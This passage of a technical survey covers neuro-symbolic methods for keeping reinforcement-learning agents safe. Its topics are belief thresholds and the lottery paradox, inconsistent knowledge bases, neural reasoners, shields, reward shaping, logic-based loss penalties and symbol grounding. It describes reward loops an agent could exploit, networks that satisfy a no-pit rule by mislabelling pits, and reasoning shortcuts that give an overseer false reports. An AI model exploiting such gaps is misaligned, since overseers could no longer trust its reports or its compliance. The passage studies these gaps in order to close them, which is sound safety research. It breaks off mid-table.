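A standard reasoner accepts only definite facts, so a designer might store a statement whenever its probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. Philosophers call the corresponding view of rational belief the Lockean thesis. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, points out that this thesis conflicts with two principles that look just as obvious: if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe both together, and it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

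The *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, shows the conflict. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If it is rational to believe anything with a probability above 95%, then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Combining these beliefs gives the belief that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win.

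Suppose exactly one of 25 unexplored cells in the grid holds a pit, and the agent has no information about which one. Each cell has a 96% probability of being free, so the program stores "free" for all 25. A shield that requires the agent to believe the next cell is free then allows every move. An agent that walks through ten of these cells has a 40% chance of falling into the pit, even though no detector failed, the probabilities are correct, and each step passed the test.

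Rejecting the principle that beliefs can be combined would remove the paradox, but it would also mean giving up closure. The reasoner can derive the pit in (3,1) only by combining its belief that there is a draught in one cell with its belief that the air is still in another.

Another response is to raise the threshold according to how many statements must all be true. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, calculate how probable each statement must be for belief in all of them to be rational, and argue that high probability and rational belief are compatible more often than the paradoxes suggest. By Adams and Levine's theorem, guaranteeing a 95% probability that 25 statements are all true requires a probability of 99.8% for each. None of the unexplored cells reaches that, so the program would correctly store nothing about them. But a designer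 rarely knows in advance how many facts a derivation will combine. A system can avoid thresholds by keeping a probability for every possible arrangement of pits, but only if few cells are uncertain.

### When the base contradicts itself

The 25 "free" cells contradict the axiom that one of them holds a pit, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose the base contains both A and "not A", and let B be any statement. A implies "A or B", and "not A" rules out A, which leaves B. The definition of "follows" gives the same result, because a contradictory base has no model, so no model can be a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is only one inconsistent closed set, and it contains every sentence of the language.

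If a shield's knowledge base contains a contradiction, the reasoner can prove both that every cell holds a pit and that every cell is free. The permissive rule, which blocks a move only if the cell provably holds a pit, then blocks every move. The strict rule, which allows a move only if the cell is provably free, allows every move, so the agent can enter a pit even though this rule looks more cautious. A shield therefore has to check that its base is consistent before it relies on any proof.

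Most reasoners detect contradictions and then stop answering. Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju warn in *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) that large ontologies built automatically are often noisy and inconsistent, and that conventional reasoners cannot deal with them. An agent that relied on such a reasoner could not use it at the steps where its readings conflict.

One remedy is to repair the knowledge base by removing some statements. Suppose the program reads "draught in (2,1)", "still air in (1,2)" and "(3,1) is free", and only (3,1) and (2,2) could hold pits. Any two of these readings are consistent with the rule about draughts, but all three together are not.

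| Reading removed | What follows from the other two |
|---|---|
| "(3,1) is free" | the only pit is in (3,1) |
| "still air in (1,2)" | the only pit is in (2,2) |
| "draught in (2,1)" | there are no pits |

Logic does not determine which reading to remove. If the two readings about air are each 99% reliable and the reading about (3,1) is 80% reliable, the obvious choice is to remove the last. The repaired base then represents it as certain that the only pit is in (3,1), but the probability is about 92% if all four arrangements of pits were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent.

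A more cautious form of inconsistency-tolerant reasoning accepts only what follows from every repair. In the example, the reasoner would still conclude that (3,1) and (2,2) do not both hold pits, but nothing more about where the pits are. It would also keep all facts unrelated to the conflict, such as which key opens d1.

Repair works on a base but not on its closure, because the closure of a contradictory base no longer shows which statements caused the contradiction. If the program adds the derived pit in (3,1) to the base as an observation, the pit stays there even after the program withdraws the draught that supported it, whereas a pit marked as derived is removed along with the draught. Both ways of storing the pit give the same closure until the program withdraws something.

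### Neural reasoners

Another way to handle bad data is to replace the reasoner with a network that approximates its answers. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Embedding Based Reasoner (EBR). EBR uses a model trained to represent every individual, concept name and role as a vector, and to estimate from these vectors how likely a simple statement such as opensWith(d1, k1) is to be true. EBR counts the statement as true if the estimate reaches a threshold. It then evaluates longer expressions with set operations, so ∃opensWith.Key covers everything that opens with some key according to the estimates.

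EBR thus works with a single interpretation, whereas a symbolic reasoner has to consider all models of the ontology. Because EBR always uses this one interpretation, a contradiction in the data cannot make every statement follow. But the interpretation need not satisfy the ontology, so it may count k1 as both a key and a door even if an axiom forbids this.

Kamdem Teyou and colleagues tested EBR on six knowledge bases, on subjects such as chemistry and family relations, but not on policies. On four of them, when the data were complete and correct and the vectors were large enough, EBR retrieved almost the same objects as symbolic reasoners (an overlap of at least 0.99). This may have required little deduction, since symbolic programs much simpler than a full reasoner gave identical answers. When they removed facts at random, all the systems got worse, but EBR matched or beat the others in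 most cases, especially when many facts were missing. When they added false facts, Pellet, HermiT and other standard reasoners stopped working on most of the knowledge bases.

They also used EBR inside four programs for class expression learning, on data with 10% inconsistency. The table gives the range of average F₁ scores across the four programs. FIC and Structural are simpler symbolic checkers that tolerate contradictions.

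| Knowledge base | EBR | FIC | Structural | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 1.00 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.66–0.87 | no result |
| Vicodi (history) | 0.36–0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 | no result |

On Vicodi, EBR did better than FIC with two of the learning programs and worse with the other two. A designer who expects contradictory readings can therefore get much of the same robustness from a symbolic checker.

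EBR lacks the guarantees of Cn. Inclusion can fail because EBR may count a fact in the data as false. Monotony can fail because retraining the model with a new fact changes the vectors, and an old conclusion may then drop below the threshold. EBR is also unsound by design, since it fills gaps with statements that are likely but do not follow logically. If most doors in a level have a key of the same colour, EBR might conclude that k3 opens d2. This guess is useful to an agent deciding where to explore, but a shield should not treat it as proof.

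An agent's facts change at every step, so a system that learns vectors for a particular set of facts would have to relearn them each time. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's *recursive reasoning network* avoids this by training once for each ontology. Given new facts, it starts with a random vector for each individual and updates the vectors one fact at a time. Several passes over the facts let information travel from one individual to another, so the vectors can come to encode an approximation of the deductive closure. However, the network learns the rules from examples of correct inferences, and its answers are predictions that can be wrong.

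*Reason-able Embeddings*, by Adamski and Potoniec, approximates a different part of the task, using a network to estimate whether one ALC expression subsumes another. A single network shared by several ontologies works almost as well as a separate one for each. It handles only general statements about concepts, so it might place RedPassableDoor under PassableDoor, but it could not locate a pit. When a conclusion has to be certain given its premises, a designer can still have a symbolic reasoner check whether it follows from a small, consistent part of the knowledge base, such as the two readings and one rule that are enough to infer the pit in (3,1).

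## Using a reasoner to constrain or guide learning

Once a reasoner has derived that (3,1) holds a pit, a program can use the result during training to block the move into (3,1), lower the reward for it, add a penalty to the network's training loss, steer the agent elsewhere while it explores, or restrict what the network can output. Only some of these methods guarantee that the agent stays out of the pit, and only if the derivation is correct.

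### Blocking unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the basic method. A designer writes a safety condition in temporal logic, such as "the agent never enters a pit", and supplies a simplified model of the environment. A program uses both to work out which actions are unsafe in each state, and the resulting shield stops the agent from taking them. The shield needs only the inputs and outputs of the learning algorithm, so it works equally well with a table or a neural network. The method's main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model. In the paper's tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.

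*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one step at a time is enough to keep an agent safe forever. A state is safe if some policy starting from it never reaches a bad state. The shield allows an action only if every state it can lead to is safe. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states, each of which has at least one allowed action. The shield is also as permissive as possible, because it never blocks an agent that would have stayed safe anyway. Both guarantees hold only within the assumed model.

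This kind of shield requires the current state, including where the pits are, but the one that Engesser and colleagues built requires only what the agent knows. A state in their *belief base POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) lists the facts of the world and the agent's explicit beliefs, and an action can change both. Moving right, for example, changes the agent's position and adds what it senses in the new cell to its beliefs. The agent observes only its own belief base, and the policy assigns an action to each possible base.

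Their test world has wumpuses, the monsters that give the wumpus world its name, in place of pits. Each one kills an agent that enters its cell and causes a smell in the neighbouring cells. The shield allows an action only if a formula about the agent's beliefs is true. For moving up, the formula is

$$\chi_{\text{Up}} = \bigwedge_{x,y}\big(\triangle\,\mathit{pos}_{x,y} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\mathit{wumpus}_{x,y+1}\big)$$

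where △ stands for explicit belief and □ for implicit belief. In words, if the agent believes it is in a cell, it must also implicitly believe that the cell above holds no wumpus. This is the strict rule from earlier sections, with wumpuses in place of pits.

To evaluate such a formula, a program breaks it into parts. It looks up explicit beliefs in the base and handles "and" and "not" in the usual way. For an implicit belief □α, it checks whether α follows from the base and the background rules, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a counterexample, which here is an arrangement of wumpuses that fits everything the agent believes but has a wumpus in the cell above. If it finds one, the shield blocks the move.

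This checking problem is PSPACE-complete when there are several agents and beliefs about beliefs can be nested to any depth. Engesser and colleagues do not allow one implicit belief inside another, and they prove that the restricted problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe to be easier. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver, and the calls can all run in parallel because none depends on the answer to another.

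### The wumpus experiment

The agent learned with a variant of Q-learning that stores the value of each action in a table, with one row per belief base. After each attempt, the program recomputed the values from all the transitions D that it had ever recorded:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here s and s′ are belief bases, not complete states of the world. Belief bases can serve as states because the wumpuses never move and the agent never forgets a smell, so the current base contains everything from the agent's past that is relevant to where the wumpuses are. A policy that depends only on the base can therefore do as well as one that uses the agent's full history.

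The grid had 7 × 7 cells and two wumpuses, which allows 1,081 arrangements. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner and −1 for meeting a wumpus. Engesser and colleagues compared four versions: plain Q-learning, Q-learning with a bonus of 0.01 for each newly discovered smell, Q-learning with the shield, and Q-learning with both. They trained each version ten times for about 30,000 attempts and regularly tested the policies on 100 new levels. They measured utility as the share of levels in which the agent reached the goal minus the share in which it died.

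All four versions learned to reach the goal in most levels. The shielded agent never ran into a wumpus and had the highest utility, but it took more steps to reach the goal. The bonus alone also raised the success rate and lowered the death rate, though by less than the shield did. The agent with both had slightly lower utility than the one with the shield alone and took slightly shorter routes. No agent could succeed every time, because in some levels the wumpuses cut off the goal or leave only risky routes to it.

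The comparison isolates the effect of deduction well, because the unshielded agent had the same record of smells and lacked only the conclusions that follow from them. It had to learn which moves were dangerous in each belief base by dying. Learning this with a table is slow, because experience with one belief base does not carry over to another, even when they differ by a single distant smell.

This experiment shows that a reasoner can run inside the learning loop and improve the result. It does not test the first two steps of the proposal because it uses no neural network, though Engesser and colleagues plan to replace the table with one. They leave it to the designer to prevent contradictory beliefs. That would be a serious gap if the observations came from probes, because a contradiction disables the strict rule.

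### Shields that use probabilities

A neural detector usually outputs a probability, and a yes-or-no shield has to round it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probability directly. If π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, the shielded policy is

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

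Suppose the agent is in (2,1) and knows that exactly one of (3,1) and (2,2) holds a pit, each equally likely. Under its policy, the agent moves right 60% of the time and back left 40%.

| Move | Old probability | Chance of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, into (3,1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| left, into (1,1) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The chance that the next move is safe rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Yang and colleagues prove that shielding can never lower this chance. If p(a) is the chance that action a is safe, the shielded policy's chance of a safe move is the average of p² divided by the average of p, both taken under the old policy. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the new chance is at least the average of p, which is the old chance. But the agent in the example still risks death 21% of the time, because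 the shield rules out an action completely only if its chance of being safe is 0.

The safety probabilities come from a program in ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a detector reports an obstacle in front of a car with probability 0.8, and a rule gives accelerating towards an obstacle a 0.9 chance of causing a crash. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. ProbLog treats the basic facts as independent unless the rules link them, and this assumption is doubtful when the facts come from several probes on the same network.

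A probabilistic shield also works better with training than a yes-or-no shield. Under a yes-or-no shield, the learning algorithm usually updates the agent's policy as if it had chosen every action, even though the shield rejected some of its choices. This mismatch can lead to a poor final policy. The probabilistic shield is differentiable, so training can adjust the network through it. Yang and colleagues add a second training signal, −log P(safe), which penalises policies that are likely to act unsafely.

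Tests of the method used a star-collecting game, a version of Pac-Man and a car-racing game, with detectors that were more than 99% accurate. The agent still committed some safety violations, but 51% fewer than an unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than one with a yes-or-no shield, and it earned slightly more reward than either. In the racing game, the yes-or-no shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect detectors. The detectors showed where the grass was but not how fast the car was moving, so the shield's model left out speed, which mattered for safety.

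Looking further ahead reduces violations but makes the program much larger. In Pac-Man, checking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57 on a normalised scale. The designer also has to write rules for what may happen in the intermediate steps, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes as potentially cumbersome.

Many designers want to accept some risk but keep the total within a fixed limit. A shield should ideally enforce the limit and never interfere with an agent that already respects it. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in every environment. Suppose the limit is 50%, chance sends the agent into room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has one fatal move. An agent that makes the fatal move in only one room has a 50% risk of dying, which is acceptable. But the shield observes only the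 room the agent has reached. If it allows both fatal moves, it also allows an agent that makes both and is certain to die. If it blocks either move, it interferes with an acceptable agent that makes only that one.

Some existing shields block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. They do not guarantee a limit on total risk, because the risks they allow can add up. Heck and colleagues propose shields that do enforce such a limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded runs. These shields have to consider the agent's history, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the risks already taken.

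### Changing the reward

A designer can also leave every action available and change the agent's rewards instead. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. The agent learns from one set of features of the world, while an authority writes rules about a different set, using a temporal logic for finite sequences of events. The agent receives extra reward for following these rules. In the grid, the authority might require the agent to close every door it has passed through, even if the agent's own features do not include whether a door behind it is open.

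The rules need not share a vocabulary with the agent's network, so an overseer could use this method without finding any learned concepts. But the method's guarantee is weaker than a shield's. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to conform to the rules "as much as possible", so a large enough reward for breaking a rule could still outweigh the reward for following it.

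Extra rewards can also have unintended effects. Suppose the agent earns 0.495 every time it steps up to a door that the reasoner classifies as passable. With γ at 0.99, walking up to the door and away again forever is worth about 24.9, far more than the 1 for reaching the goal. *Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out:

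$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 0.5 beside a passable door and 0 elsewhere. Stepping up to the door then earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Stepping away costs 0.5, which is worth 0.495 at the start of the loop because it comes one step later. The loop earns nothing overall. The same cancellation happens on any route, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

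$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as T grows. The second depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the optimal policies remain optimal. In tasks that can end early, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to 0, or the leftover term will make some endings more rewarding than others.

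*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the 1999 theorem also has a converse. An extra reward that depends only on the transition and preserves the optimal policies in every environment must have the form given in the theorem, apart from a rescaling of the reward. The 0.01 bonus for new smells in the wumpus experiment does not have this form. It cannot cause endless loops, because the agent receives it only once per smell, but it can make a detour worthwhile. Engesser and colleagues kept the bonus small for this reason.

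Potential-based shaping therefore suits advice from an unreliable reasoner. If the reasoner wrongly classifies a door as passable, the agent may learn more slowly, but the optimal policies stay the same. For the same reason, shaping cannot enforce a safety rule. If the original reward makes a risky shortcut past a pit optimal, it stays optimal after shaping. To rule out the shortcut, an overseer has to change the task's real incentives, as restraining bolts do, or block the move.

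### Adding a penalty to the loss

Logic can also be added to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) tests this on a 5 × 5 grid where crosses are worth 1 point, circles −1 and squares 0. The agent collects an object by moving onto its cell. An attempt ends after 50 steps or when no crosses are left.

They added several parts to a dueling DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. One part divides the picture of the grid into 25 patches and estimates what each contains. Another predicts the reward for moving onto an object of that kind. Four axioms guide the training:

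1. Every shape has a label.
2. No shape has two labels.
3. Different shapes do not have the same label.
4. If one action has a higher predicted immediate reward than another, it also has a higher Q-value.

The network's labels have degrees between 0 and 1, so the axioms need *fuzzy* truth values. "Not A" has the value 1 − A, and "A and B" has the product of the two values. If a patch is a circle to degree 0.7 and a cross to degree 0.4, then it is both to degree 0.28, and this case satisfies the second axiom to degree 0.72. For "every", SymDQN combines the individual values x₁ to xₙ as

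$$1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-x_i)^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 8, this weights the worst cases heavily. If nine cases have the value 1 and a tenth has 0.2, the result is about 0.40, compared with a plain average of 0.92. The loss for the first three axioms is 1 minus their combined truth value. The network learns from these axioms to keep the shapes apart without labelled pictures, but the axioms do not determine which label belongs to which shape.

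The last added part is a filter that removes actions whose predicted immediate reward is well below the best available. Amador and Gierasimczuk used it only during testing. To separate the effects of the parts, they trained five versions of the agent, each five times for 250 epochs of 50 attempts. An agent's score is the share of the best possible reward that it earned.

| Version | Score after 50 epochs | Score after 250 epochs | Circles collected after 50 epochs | Circles collected after 250 epochs |
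|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN alone | 0.24 | 0.64 | 19% | 10% |
| with labels and reward prediction (axioms 1–3) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 17% | 8% |
| with axiom 4 as well | 0.26 | 0.53 | 2% | 0% |
| with the filter instead of axiom 4 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0% | 0% |
| with both | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0% | 0% |

The symbolic labels mainly helped early in training. Axiom 4 made the agent avoid circles but lowered its score, probably because the axiom ranks actions by the next reward alone, while a Q-value should include later rewards. If a row of circles separates the agent from many crosses, the best policy is to go through the row and lose a point, but the axiom penalises the network for learning this.

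A penalty does not guarantee that a network will obey an axiom, even a correct one. Training reduces a sum of several terms, so the network can keep violating the axiom if this improves its predictions elsewhere. The penalty also applies only to situations that occur in training, so the trained network may violate the axiom in new ones. The filter acts directly on each decision, as a shield does, and in these tests the agent using it collected no circles from the start. But the filter does not guarantee compliance either, because it relies on learned labels and learned reward predictions.

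### Biasing exploration

Some methods use logic as advice that the agent can eventually overrule. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, trains a DQN on larger tasks using rules that other researchers had extracted from solutions to small ones. The rules for the DoorKey task come from a 5 × 5 grid with a single key. Their advice is to pick up a key that matches the door, open the door with it, and go to the goal once the way is open. The rules are incomplete and may be wrong in larger grids.

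A DQN normally explores by taking a random action with probability ε, which shrinks during training. Here the random choice favours the actions that follow from the rules. Each recommended action has weight ρ and every other action has weight 1 − ρ, where ρ is the designer's degree of trust in the rules. DoorKey has five actions, so with ρ = 0.8, as in the main experiments, a single recommended action has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125, compared with 0.2 each under ordinary exploration.

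When the agent is not exploring, the program multiplies each action's Q-value by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight, and picks the action with the highest result. This usually favours recommended actions too, though the effect weakens as ε falls. However, the formula penalises recommended actions when Q-values are negative. If two actions both have a Q-value of −1, multiplying makes the recommended one more negative, so the agent takes the other. This problem rarely shows in these tasks because their rewards are never negative, but in a grid where falling into a pit loses a point, the formula could steer the agent away from good actions.

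Veronese and colleagues compared the method with a plain DQN and with one that received extra reward for completing sub-goals. One set of tasks was in OfficeWorld, a 9 × 12 grid where the agent fetches coffee and mail or visits three rooms in order. The method's rules came from easier versions of these tasks, with coffee only or with two rooms. By the end of training, the method had the highest average reward in both tasks.

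In an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with one key, all three methods did about equally well. With two or four keys, the new method earned more than twice the return of the plain DQN. In a 16 × 16 grid with one or two keys, only the new method reached an acceptable return, and with four keys all three did badly. The researchers tuned the plain DQN on the easy tasks and did not retune it for the hard ones. The gains therefore show that the rules help when a designer reuses settings from easier tasks, and a retuned DQN might come closer.

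In separate tests of the two changes on the 8 × 8 grid with four keys, rescaling the Q-values gave nearly all of the gain. Biased exploration alone helped less, but it made the agent improve faster at the beginning. Results were worse when ρ was 0.5 or below, or close to 1, where the agent relied too heavily on rules from a simpler task.

This approach does not guarantee safety, because every action keeps some probability. In tabular Q-learning, this also protects the learning process, since the agent can still discover that a recommendation is bad. *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents* (Veronese, 2026) describes earlier work that uses this property. A program repeatedly learned rules from the agent's recent experience and used them to bias the agent's next round of exploration, without losing the usual guarantee that the agent eventually finds an optimal policy. Few other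 systems have this loop from agent to rules and back. But the rules came from the agent's behaviour, in a vocabulary that the designers supplied, and the agent used a table rather than a neural network.

### Ontologies in the learning loop

None of the systems described so far in this section uses description logic. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (Ghanadbashi, 2024) combines ontologies and inference rules with several learning algorithms, including DQN and proximal policy optimisation. The test tasks involved traffic lights, computing jobs, factory schedules and heating. The ontology can affect what the agent observes, which goals it pursues and which actions it considers. For example, one rule adjusts recorded waiting times at a junction to account for vehicles the sensors cannot detect, and another hides unavailable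 servers.

Ghanadbashi reports better performance than the standard algorithms. The thesis uses rule-based inference and the subsumption hierarchy, but it is unclear whether a complete description-logic reasoner runs during training. This thesis is the closest case found in a partial search of the literature, so others may exist.

Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, avoid running a reasoner at every step by compiling the ontology in advance. They turn an ontology in ALC with inverse roles into a *circuit*, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. The circuit takes a description of two objects and the roles between them. In its simplest form, it outputs 1 if the description is consistent with the ontology and 0 if not.

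An ontology might have the names Door, Key and opensWith, with axioms that nothing is both a door and a key, that only doors open with anything, and that only keys open them. For two objects, there are five yes-or-no questions: whether each is a door, whether each is a key, and whether the first opens with the second. Only 10 of the 32 possible sets of answers are consistent with these axioms. Nine have no opensWith link, since each object can be a door, a key or neither. In the tenth, the first object is a door that opens with the second, which is a key.

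An ordinary classifier answers the five questions separately and may give any of the 32 combinations. Lazzari and colleagues use the circuit as the output layer. The rest of the network sets the weights inside the circuit, which spreads all the probability over the 10 consistent combinations. The prediction is the most probable of these, so it cannot contradict the ontology, whatever the network has learned. They also tried using the circuit as a penalty in the loss, like the axioms in SymDQN.

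Their data were artificial: they generated an ontology with ten concepts and five roles, and four datasets of noisy observations that fit it.

| Method | Predictions consistent with the ontology | Predictions with every label correct |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 1–31% | 6–31% |
| circuit as a penalty | 98–100% | 6–31% |
| circuit as the output layer | 100% | 22–50% |

The output layer also made more predictions entirely correct, although at least half still contained a mistake. An ontology can rule out only impossible answers, and many wrong answers are consistent with it. In a second test, Lazzari and colleagues supplied the types of the objects and had the network predict only the roles. The penalty then brought no clear benefit. On three of the datasets, between 68% and 79% of the predictions were consistent, whether or not the penalty was used. The output layer still reached 100%.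 The main practical obstacle is that compiling a large ontology can take exponential time.

These networks were classifiers, but a policy with a layer of named concepts could use the same design. In the earlier DoorKey example, the network predicted that there was a closed door to the agent's right and that the agent could move right. A circuit built from the rules of the game would give that combination a probability of 0. The simulator could supply the correct labels for training.

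However, the circuit checks only two objects at a time, and a game state may contain dozens. It could accept d1 as a door when paired with k1 and as a key when paired with k2. To prevent this, the designer would have to make each object keep the same labels in every pair, or compile one much larger formula for the whole state. Inferring that the pit is in (3,1) also involves combining readings from different steps, so the circuit would need the agent's earlier observations as well as its current ones.

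Description logic has no actions, but a designer could add a role called *enters* and state that the agent never enters a pit. If the circuit then predicts the labels and the move together, the network can satisfy the rule either by avoiding the pit at (3,1) or by labelling (3,1) as free and entering it. If the goal lies beyond (3,1) and the pit is rarely fatal in training, the reward may favour mislabelling. Because the circuit accepts known facts as input, the designer can prevent this by fixing the labels first and letting the circuit choose only the move. The labels would then have to come from a detector that the reward does not train.

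## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

Rules and reasoners work only with names, so a network can satisfy a rule against entering pits by mislabelling the pits. A name's meaning depends on its grounding, the link between the symbol and the observations or activations that make it true. Researchers can establish this link with labelled examples, as when fitting a probe. If a network has to learn the link from rewards or rules alone, several meanings may fit them equally well.

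### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define the problem for classifiers in which a network reads concepts from an input and fixed rules turn these concepts into an answer. Let g be the true values of the concepts in some situation, α(g) the values that the network reports, and β(c) the answer that follows from the values c. The grounding is correct if α(g) = g for every g. The network has a *reasoning shortcut* if α(g) differs from g in at least one case, but

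$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad\text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in training}$$

In their main example, a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other still stops whenever it should. More training data would not help, because the confusion never produces a wrong answer. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

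If each g always leads to the same report, the shortcuts can be counted:

$$\text{number of shortcuts} = \big|\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in training}\}\big| - 1$$

The −1 removes the correct grounding. For the car, the network must classify an empty road correctly, because the car may go only in that case. It can classify each of the other three cases (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 possible groundings, 26 of them shortcuts.

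The three labelling axioms of SymDQN, the agent that collects crosses and avoids circles, allow many groundings. A patch of its grid can contain a cross, a circle, a square, the agent or nothing. Suppose we count these as five shapes and give the network five labels. If each shape has exactly one label, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible assignments. Requiring different labels for different shapes reduces this to 5! = 120, and only one of these matches the designer's intended names.

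The agent can play equally well with any assignment of labels to objects, because it also learns which reward goes with each label. If label 3 ends up marking crosses, the agent learns that label 3 is worth a point. Marconato and colleagues list SymDQN among the systems in which shortcuts do not appear, because it examines each patch separately and has extra knowledge of the environment. A problem arises if the designer has decided in advance that label 3 means "circle" and passes it to a reasoner under that name. Also fixing the rewards in advance, at 1 for "cross" and −1 for "circle", would determine which objects those two labels mark. The other three labels could still be assigned in 3! = 6 ways, because squares and empty cells are both worth 0 and the agent never steps onto itself.

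All 120 assignments give each of the five shapes its own label, so a person could correct the names afterwards by looking at an example of each label. This fails if the network has merged two concepts, such as cross and square, under one label, because renaming the label doesn't separate them.

### The gem and the pickaxe

Elena Umili and colleagues found the same ambiguity in agents that learn from rewards. Their 2024 system is called neural reward machines. According to Marconato and colleagues, a designer writes the task in temporal logic, and a program converts it into an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. A network reads symbols from what the agent sees, the symbols advance the automaton, and the reward depends on the stage.

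In one task, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, and must always avoid lava. It can collect the two items in either order, so swapping their names doesn't change the reward.

| What the agent reaches | What a network with swapped names reports | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| gem | pickaxe | one item found |
| pickaxe | gem | both items found |
| door | door | task complete |

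Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the four things, only the intended one and this swap give the right reward on every route. If the network labeled the door as anything else, the automaton would never register success. If it labeled lava as "gem" or "pickaxe", the automaton would count a fatal step as progress.

Umili and colleagues found a very large number of shortcuts in the temporal-logic tasks that researchers commonly use. These shortcuts did not harm learning on a single task, because the agent only misnames objects and still tells the relevant ones apart. But they can harm transfer. If the next task is to fetch the gem and leave the pickaxe, an agent that has swapped the two names will fetch the pickaxe.

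The swap also misleads an overseer who sees "gem collected" about what the agent carries. If an ontology states that pickaxes break rock, a reasoner will conclude that an agent carrying only the gem can break rock. The derivation is valid and the knowledge base is consistent, so checking either one would not reveal the error.

A designer can look for shortcuts before training, since they depend on the task and on what the network can learn. Umili and colleagues' algorithm finds every shortcut that the temporal rules permit, and runs more than a thousand times faster than trying all the assignments. For classifiers, a program called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts by counting the solutions of a logical formula. Marconato and colleagues show that if the count is zero, a network of the usual probabilistic design that fits the training answers perfectly must have the correct grounding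 in the situations that training covers. This assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

In follow-up work, the agent has to learn the automaton as well as the symbols. The researchers used shortcut detection to reduce the number of stages and symbols together, which made the learned automaton much smaller. For instance, if lava and pits always end an attempt the same way, one symbol could cover both. The smaller automaton is easier to read, but it may omit a distinction that a later task needs.

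### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL starts from a rough meaning for each symbol and refines it through play. Its policy contains rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes a short program for the same relation. The program for "left of a ladder" might require the player to be to the left of the ladder and at about the same height.

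During training, *GRAIL* compares the network with this program at 49 × 49 relative positions and adds the disagreement to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\left(1 - \kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{\text{align}}$$

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and c sets the strength of the alignment signal. With κ = 1, the signal falls to zero by the end of training, so the language model guides the agent early on and training ends with the reward alone.

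The agents were tested on three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a child. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and in Skiing, the player steers between flags. The agents first trained for 10 million steps without enemies, using only the logical rules. The table gives their average scores over three training runs. Higher scores are better. Skiing scores are negative, so the best is the one closest to zero.

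| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
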